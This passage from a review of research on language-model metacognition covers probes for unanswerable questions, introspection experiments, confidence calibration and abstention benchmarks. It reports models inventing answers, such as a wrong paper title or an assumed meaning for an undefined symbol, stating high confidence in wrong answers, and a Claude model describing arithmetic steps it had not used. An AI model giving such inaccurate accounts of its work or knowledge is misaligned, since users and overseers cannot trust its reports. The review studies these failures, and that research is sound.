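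The same circuit can also allow the model to invent an answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which held back the apology even though the model could not name any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity had a similar effect in Reder and Ritter's experiment, where familiar pairs of numbers made people expect to remember sums they had never learned.

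Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in the openly available models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (the last number is the model's size in billions of weights). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of features, to search for features active on one group of names and not the other.

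The best features worked for all four categories. One feature responded to the film "12 Angry Men", while another responded to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The network's middle layers can evidently detect that a whole name is new, even when every word in it is common.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. All of these effects were weaker in the two larger models. The unknown-name feature works partly by reducing attention to the name in the later parts of the network that retrieve facts about it.

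Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before it was trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The signal was much more weakly connected to what the model says about its own knowledge. When they asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features altered this only a little.

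They also looked for a more general sign that something was wrong in a smaller chat model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that it answered. One feature, measured before the answer began, separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", used of a fire's cause, so it appears to represent information that nobody has disclosed or discovered.

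A familiarity signal can help detect an invented disease or a misspelt name. It is much less likely to help with the question about leopards with wings, which contains no unfamiliar word, or with an arithmetic problem that leaves out a price. For inputs like these, researchers have looked for a signal that the question as a whole has no answer.

### Training a probe to detect unanswerable questions

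To train a probe, a researcher first collects inputs of two known kinds, for example answerable and unanswerable questions. They run the model on each one and record its activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for activations x from unanswerable questions and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. Finally, they test the probe on questions that it has not seen. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might learn to work out for itself whether a question has an answer, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

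Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used probes on five small reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their 1,000 test problems came from a set of competition mathematics problems altered to have no answer. The alterations delete key information, make it ambiguous, add unrealistic conditions, bring in unrelated objects or remove the question itself. The researchers told the models not to introduce assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information.

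The models did so on 18%, 22%, 35%, 45% and 52% of the problems. On 17% to 29% of problems, a model filled the gap and gave a definite answer. For instance, when a problem asked for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, whose definition had been removed, a model assumed that it meant addition and answered 0. On another 31% to 54%, the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after remarking several times that something seemed to be missing. Liu and colleagues call this "cognitive fixation".

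The probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using activations sampled throughout the models' reasoning. A probe's output at each point was the average of its predictions over the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, and for most of the models it passed 80% by the end. The activations therefore separated the two kinds of problem much better than the models' final answers did.

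In a second test, Liu and colleagues took problems where a model had failed and interrupted its reasoning. They stopped it at the word "wait" if it had run out of tokens, and at paragraph breaks if it had invented an answer. At each stopping point they asked the model to answer immediately and, separately, to explain why the question was unanswerable.

| | Problems with an invented answer | Problems that ran out of tokens |
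|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" when asked to answer at once | 19–47% | 53–85% |
| Correct explanation of why the question is unanswerable | 81–98% | 97–99% |

The ranges run from the lowest of the five models to the highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it, so a model that answers an unanswerable question errs "knowingly".

### Did the models err knowingly?

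The correct explanations are the least convincing part of the case, because asking a model why a question is unanswerable tells it that the question is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with answerable problems, where a model might invent a flaw just as readily. The explanations do show that the models could usually find the flaw once told to look. Markman's 12-year-olds were in much the same position, and it would be odd to claim that they had knowingly accepted her contradictory essays.

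The request to answer at once is fairer, since it does not mention a flaw. But a problem seems to have counted if the model abstained at even one stopping point, and long reasoning contains many. Liu and colleagues also give the share of all stopping points at which the models abstained. It was 70% to 87% on problems where the model went on to abstain, 6% to 37% on those where it invented an answer, and 10% to 28% on those where it ran out of tokens. In both kinds of failure, the model usually did not abstain even when it was stopped and asked for an answer.

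The probe results have a different weakness. The probe may have learned to recognise the alterations, since deleting a condition or a question changes a problem's length and wording, and the training and test problems had the same five kinds of alteration. The probe also used activations from the model's reasoning, so once the model had written that the problem never defines ⊗, the probe could respond to that sentence. This would explain why its accuracy rose during the reasoning. The signal would still be useful, but a person could also find it by reading the reasoning.

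What the study does establish is that the signal is good enough to act on. Liu and colleagues had the probe check the reasoning at the end of each segment. When the estimated probability that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction and closed the reasoning. The instruction warned that the question might lack information, prohibited assumptions, and told the model to reply "I don't know" if any step depended on a missing value. They tried this on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems:

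| | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Abstentions rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. With the intervention, the models also gave the right reason on 53% to 69% of the unanswerable problems, so most of the abstentions came with a correct explanation. Much of the improvement came from the instruction. When the researchers cut the reasoning short without it, invented answers became more common than with no intervention.

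For three of the models, Liu and colleagues also tried using the model's own answers instead of the probe, inserting the instruction whenever the model answered "I don't know" at a stopping point. Abstention reached 53%, 42% and 67% with this method, compared with 61%, 74% and 75% with the probe. In these models, reading the activations was a better way to detect that something was wrong than asking the model.

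The method also worked on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems from other sources, where abstention rose by 7 to 30 points and accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than 2. Because the probe was trained on the competition problems, this is some evidence that it detects more than features specific to one dataset. But both datasets are mathematical, so the result may not carry over to garbled messages or to false premises about other subjects.

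### Separating a signal from the wording

One way to test whether a probe has merely learned the wording is to keep the wording almost constant. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Such a model may answer a question about an image without using the image, even when it is provided. The paper examines whether the model's activations reveal when this happens.

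Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model used the image, so the researchers ran each question once with its image and once without. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer given with the image a "mirage". If the model objected that the image was missing when run without it, they assumed that the answer given with the image was based on it. They set the remaining cases aside as ambiguous. The labels are only a rough guide, because a model might use an image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

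They then had another model rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one phrasing produced a mirage and another did not. From each such group the researchers kept one answer of each kind, which gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the answers alone. These are the accuracies on three benchmarks combined, with a linear probe that read the residual stream, the main set of activations that passes from layer to layer:

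| | Probe on activations | Classifier on words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, trained on matched pairs | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, trained on matched pairs | 61% | 52% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, trained on all examples | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, trained on all examples | 59% | 73% |

With matched pairs, the activations carried some information that the words did not, but the advantage was 7 to 9 points, on a test where guessing would have scored 50%. With unmatched examples, a classifier without access to the activations did better than the probe. A probe accuracy of 70% or 80% therefore means little without a test of how well a classifier does from the words alone. The same test would be worth running for the mathematics probes.

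A probe that used the change in activations between runs with and without the image did much better, reaching 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen on the matched pairs. This may be partly because the labels also came from comparing the two runs.

The linear probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because mirages have two causes. A model may guess the answer from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Questions in VQA-RAD contain few clues to the answer, so a model that does not use the scan has to rely mostly on an imagined image, while the other benchmarks involve a mix of both causes. To test this, they measured how much the question text raised the probability that Ovis gave to the right answer. As they expected, the text raised it on the other two benchmarks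 but not on VQA-RAD. But the probes did not improve when they were trained only on questions that seemed to need the image, or only on questions that did not.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and describe their main finding as correlational. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out, they did not test any intervention, so we don't know whether changing these activations would make a model look at the image. Their probes read activations from the finished answer. A system could use the probes to check a reply before sending it, but the probes don't show that the model detected a problem when it received the question.

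### Can a model report its own signals?

In all of these studies, researchers read the activations from outside the model, which a user cannot do. A model might report such a signal itself, but its account of its own workings may be invented. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The model used many mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but when asked how it got the answer, it described steps it had not used.

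To check a model's report about its internal state, a researcher needs to know that state independently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, therefore created the state. To find a pattern that represents a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked about the word and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, added the "dust" pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

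With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, to check that the injections did not simply make the model agree with everything. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

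These conditions made detection easier than it would be with a real fault, because the model knew what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Even that question gave the model a hint, which it would not get from a user whose attachment had failed to upload.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, the model replied that it had meant to write the word. It evidently compared the word with what its earlier activations represented. To notice a misreading, a model would need to make a similar comparison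 between its interpretation and the input, but the experiment does not show that models do this.

Post-training also seems to affect how well models detect injected thoughts. None of the pretrained models Lindsey tested did better than chance, and some versions of Claude that were trained less to refuse requests often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without self-reports, using a method from research on animals, which cannot give them. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers. It sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past performance it has seen. A model that can use an internal signal of confidence should answer the questions it would get right and pass the others to its teammate.

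Many of the models Ackerman tested relied to some extent on an internal signal of confidence when choosing whether to answer a question, and newer models did so more. Ackerman measured this by correlating a model's choice to answer with whether it had got the question right on an earlier test, after removing whatever the question's topic, length and other visible features could explain. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Because a model's internal signal may itself be a poor guide to correctness, Ackerman also replaced the earlier test score with the spread of the model's token probabilities on that test, for models that reveal them. The best model then reached nearly 0.5.

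Visible features of the questions often influenced a model's choice to answer or pass as much as the internal signal did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models passed on questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored what its stronger member would have scored alone, by 5 and 9 points on two of the four question sets. None of the questions were faulty, so the game tests whether a model can use its confidence in an answer and gives only indirect evidence about whether it can detect a faulty question.

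Ji-An and colleagues tested how much of its activations a model can report, using a method modelled on neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity. They chose several directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and, for each direction, labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where their activations fell along it. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one, which it did better with more examples. It did best on a direction that corresponded to whether the behaviour in the sentence was moral, and worse on directions that had no clear meaning or accounted for little of the variation in its activations. On all of them it fell well short of what an ideal observer could have achieved, so the model could report only a small part of what its network represented.

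However, a reader with no access to the network could also learn to pick out the immoral sentences from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) similarly objects that positive results in earlier neurofeedback tests of whether models can control their activations could have a superficial explanation. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore altered the internal state of Gemma and Llama models to see whether their reports would change. The reports did change, which would not have happened if the models had relied on surface patterns alone. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

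### What counts as introspection

People can usually tell that they are hungry without the evidence that someone else would need. Philosophers call this privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for privileged access in 21 openly available models. They compared each model's answer to a direct question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probability that the model assigned to the sentence itself. That probability directly measures what the model has learned about the language.

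A match between a model's answers and its own probabilities would not be enough to show introspection, because models trained on similar text have similar probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than would be expected from another model with nearly identical knowledge. They found no sign of introspection by this measure.

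*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection so that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The experiments tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Models sometimes appeared to do this, but they were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They may have been judging from the style of the text, which an outsider could also do.

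*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. Lindsey takes a position between this definition and one that does. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to come from the model reading its own output. His fourth condition is that the model must internally represent the fact that it is in that state, so an impulse to write "dust" would not count by itself. The experiments offer only indirect evidence that models meet this fourth condition.

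Researchers disagree in the same way about the word "metacognition". Liu, Gani and colleagues noted that it is used loosely, but their survey also describes research that reserves it for judgements of competence based on internal representations. The survey also lists studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models have metacognition. The disagreement is partly about facts, since Lindsey tested different models on very different tasks from Song, Hu and Mahowald, and partly about how much a model has to do for the word to apply.

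*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that parts of a network that help detect injected anomalies also help report signals that arise during normal processing. This makes experiments like Lindsey's more relevant to natural faults. But the paper's results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without special training.

For many faulty inputs, a user has little reason to care which definition is right. If a problem leaves out a price, the omission is visible in the text, and a warning is equally useful whether the model used its own activations or reread the problem as another reader would. But when a model misreads a question, nothing in the input is wrong. A second reader could still catch the error by answering the question independently and comparing answers. Catching it before the model answers requires detecting how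 the model has interpreted the question, and that information exists only in the activations.

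## How well models judge whether their answers are right

Most users can't see a model's activations, so they must rely on how confident the model seems. Researchers test this confidence by grading many answers and comparing the grades with the model's confidence in each answer. Nearly all the questions in these tests have been clear, so the results mainly concern knowledge and reasoning. They also matter for comprehension, because a model that cannot report doubt about its answers is unlikely to be better at reporting doubt about its understanding of a question.

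### Four ways to measure confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure. A researcher can average them over the whole answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages their logarithms, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long:

confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

Here L is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first token. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores the same as one with two tokens at 0.6. Cacioli cautions that the score measures fluency, so a correct answer can score low because its wording is unusual. Some companies also do not reveal their models' token probabilities.

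Researchers can instead ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes more computation, and it fails when a question has many correct answers. For example, a model asked for any prime number below 100 might give ten different correct answers.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for the percentage chance that its answer is right. Users can also judge its confidence from wording such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls these explicit statements the true test of a model's metacognitive confidence, because with other methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. That is a fair standard for judging whether a model can communicate its uncertainty to users, but a developer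 who only wants to catch errors can use whichever method works.

A model's token probabilities can show doubt about an answer when its stated confidence does not. A stated percentage is generated text, so it probably depends on how people write about confidence as well as on any information the network has about whether the answer is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two measures on 2,487 medical exam questions. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90% and 100%, and it stayed above 80% whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but varied more. When a model chose the right option, that option often had almost all the probability. When it chose a wrong one, the probability was frequently spread over several options.

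*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports a test in which four models answered 237 questions and rated their confidence, with a score of 8 or more counted as high. Each model gave high scores to between 88% and 94% of its wrong answers. A nurse who checked only the answers with lower scores would have seen 2 of Gemini 2.0 Pro's 32 errors.

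Models' hedging is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues survey several studies of whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. Leading models, open and commercial, largely failed to match the two, even with prompts designed to help them, although telling a model that it had good metacognition helped. A model might state something as plain fact when it would have given a different answer on half of its attempts. A model whose wording matched its uncertainty could still be wrong, since its certainty might be misplaced.

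### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). It tested mainly pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave the options well-calibrated probabilities. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. Of all the study's tests, this one comes closest to presenting a faulty question, because the right response was sometimes to reject all the other answers.

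For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then asked it, in a new prompt, whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gave to (A). Without examples to follow, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions. Models of all sizes were better at judging the answers of smaller models.

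*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate of how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. After training on trivia, P(IK) separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. The AUROC was only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on guessing the missing last word of a passage. P(IK) was also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because it was too low.

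P(IK) responded to the input, rising when the researchers supplied a relevant document and reacting appropriately to both helpful and misleading hints on mathematics problems. The researchers also compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is weak evidence for the privileged access that Song, Hu and Mahowald later looked for and did not find, though the models in this comparison had been specially trained for the task.

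Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after post-training on human preferences, and its calibration looked very poor. They suggest that such training concentrates probability on the outputs that receive the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At 2.5, for example, probabilities of 95% and 5% for two options become about 76% and 24%.

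This change of temperature makes the model less confident, but when there are two options it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so it can repair calibration without affecting discrimination. Post-training had apparently inflated the model's confidence without removing the information in it. Cacioli's figures for Llama 3 8B fit this. On trivia, the pretrained version had an AUROC of 0.85 and the chat version 0.83. But these figures cover only one pair of small models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier post-training might do damage that a change of temperature could not undo.

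### A few favourite percentages

Developers who cannot see a model's token probabilities usually ask it to state its confidence as a score from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected such scores from six models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent scores made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

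| | Favourite score | Share of responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 0.74 |

Answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at 100 were correct 79% of the time, and answers that GPT-5.2 scored at 95 were correct 85% of the time. Each model seems to give its most common score partly by default, unless something prompts a lower one. The lower scores still help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, which is why the AUROC figures are fairly good.

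Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' scores crowded even closer to the top, whereas a model that understood the instruction would have spread them over the new range. On a scale from 0 to 73, the models still chose multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's scores fell clearly outside the permitted range. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best, with every model's scores separating right from wrong answers somewhat better than on the standard scale. That change is easy to make, though the gains were small for the better models.

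### Adjusting for ability: meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC depends partly on how hard the questions are for the model, which makes it difficult to compare models of different ability. Psychologists have a correction for this problem in people. It starts from d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone does a task with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence appeared in a text. Let H be the share of sentences from the text to which the person says yes, and F the share of other sentences to which they also say yes. Then

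d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who says yes to 84% of the sentences that appeared and 16% of those that didn't has a d′ of about 2. Guessing gives 0.

The person also rates their confidence in each response. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same relationship between confidence and correctness. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′. An M-ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflected all the information behind their responses. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, so their confidence reflected only part of that information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach for AI systems wherever possible, but notes that recent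 research has questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of ability and of a general tendency to be confident.

Dai and Wang report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Cacioli raises a more basic objection to such ratios. In an open question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?", the model does not choose between two responses, so there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by. Researchers can calculate one by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and high confidence as a yes, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and the ratio no longer compares monitoring with ability. Dai and Wang calculated d′ this way, so their M-ratios are less informative than their AUROC figures. Their result for the 0 to 20 scale does not depend on the ratio, because meta-d′ itself also rose for every model.

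Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the same paper and replaced it with a measure from information theory:

share of uncertainty removed = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

Cacioli measured how much a model's confidence score reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The study used 224,000 answers from four small open models, with confidence scores based on token probabilities. On trivia, the scores reduced the uncertainty by 15% for Gemma 2 9B and 30% for the pretrained Llama 3 8B. For all four models, they reduced it least on science and technology.

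The difference affects how much a developer gains by having a model decline to answer when it is unsure. If each model answered only the half of the trivia questions it was most confident about, Llama's accuracy would rise 26 points, from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's would rise 17 points, from 63% to 80%. AUROC is simpler than the new measure and ranked the four models in the same order, so using it would have led to the same conclusions.

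Earlier versions of the paper also reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. That finding came largely from faulty marking. The marking software rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, the relationship weakened on trivia and vanished on a second set of questions. Errors like this can distort studies of confidence, because marking a correct answer wrong makes the model look overconfident.

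### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks, which makes for a fairer comparison than setting model benchmarks beside studies of reading. In five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, they predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what hand-drawn sketches depicted, and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, they estimated their scores both before and after the main round. These are the averages for the sketches and the first trivia quiz:

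| | Number right | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
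| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Bittel wrote in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from the researchers' university, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations. In the paper, however, Haiku's estimates improved in both studies that included it, and Sonnet's improved in one of two. People's estimates on the trivia quiz became no more accurate and dropped below 11, the score they could have expected from guessing between two options.

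The players got no feedback during the main round, so to improve their estimates they had to learn from the experience of answering, such as how often no good guess came to mind. Cash and colleagues suspect that chatbots lack such cues altogether, but that seems too strong, since Gemini gave somewhat higher confidence to the sketches it got right (AUROC 0.74, though based on only about 28 correct guesses). It had some information about which individual answers were right, but did not use it to estimate its total.

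Overall, the chatbots judged their own answers slightly better than people did. Their estimates of their scores were more accurate in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 7. They were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in 4. Some of these comparisons are not very informative, because people did barely better than chance on the trivia questions, and nobody can tell which of their pure guesses will be right.

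### Predicting success on a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on tasks before starting them. On 1,140 programming tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models from Anthropic did improve. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task before making their prediction.

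They then gave the models feedback, which Cash and colleagues had not done in their main rounds. Each model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned a dollar if it accepted an offer and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. Accepting therefore brought an expected profit only when the probability of success was above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

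By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The gain came almost entirely from greater caution, since Sonnet became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers and roughly broke even. After all nine offers, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own predictions, so control worked reasonably well and the weakness was in monitoring.

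In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, because its confidence gradually rose even on tasks that it would eventually fail. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about each task, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it does not cover the much more capable agents released in 2026.

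According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning raised models' scores but made the models worse at telling which of their answers were right. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones similarly weakened this ability. This may be because a long argument for an answer makes the answer look well supported, even when the argument is unsound.

Models also use their confidence poorly when deciding how long to reason. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested nine models on 100 questions, asking for their confidence before and after they reasoned about each one. In most models, higher confidence went with higher accuracy at both points. It would be sensible to put more effort into questions where confidence is low, but none of the models did so consistently. Anthropic's models wrote less when they were confident, while several open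 models wrote more.

A model's confidence in individual cases seems to be a better guide to its accuracy than its rating of its own skill at a whole type of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. Within many tasks, however, a model was more accurate on the cases where it gave more extreme probabilities, so those probabilities are useful for deciding when it should abstain. The physics and music students showed roughly the opposite pattern. They knew which subject they were better at, but not which texts within it they had understood.

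### Declining to answer factual questions

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It records how often a model is right, and reports a hallucination rate for the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

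hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

On a separate net score, which runs from −100 to 100, correct answers add points, wrong answers subtract them and refusals count as neutral. The score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, it has the same break-even point as the offers of work, and guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

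In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis lists only the leading scores for each measure, and the figures marked "about" below follow from them:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
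| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Out of every hundred questions, Fable answered about nine more correctly and about 17 more wrongly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The model that answered the most questions correctly was therefore not the one that most reliably said it didn't know.

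The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that were wrong. Fable's rate was 69%, but among its answers that were simply right or wrong, about 24% were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. As a model learns more, the rate falls only if the model also declines a larger share of the questions it still can't answer. A model that always guesses has a rate of 100% whether it gets 30% or 95% of the questions right, although the weaker model would give a user wrong answers 14 times as often.

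At the other extreme, a model that declines every question has a perfect rate of zero. A low rate could therefore come from good discrimination or from general caution, as with Sonnet and the offers of work. To tell the two apart, Artificial Analysis would need to know how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. The net score penalises excessive caution indirectly, because a model misses out on a point whenever it declines a question it could have answered correctly.

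### Confidence in an answer to the wrong question

All of these measures assume that the model has understood the question. As with the altered cowboy riddle, a model can be confident in an answer that fits a different question. Agreement among ten attempts doesn't reveal the error if the model misreads the riddle the same way each time. P(True) makes the model reread the question, but the same network can make the same mistake again.

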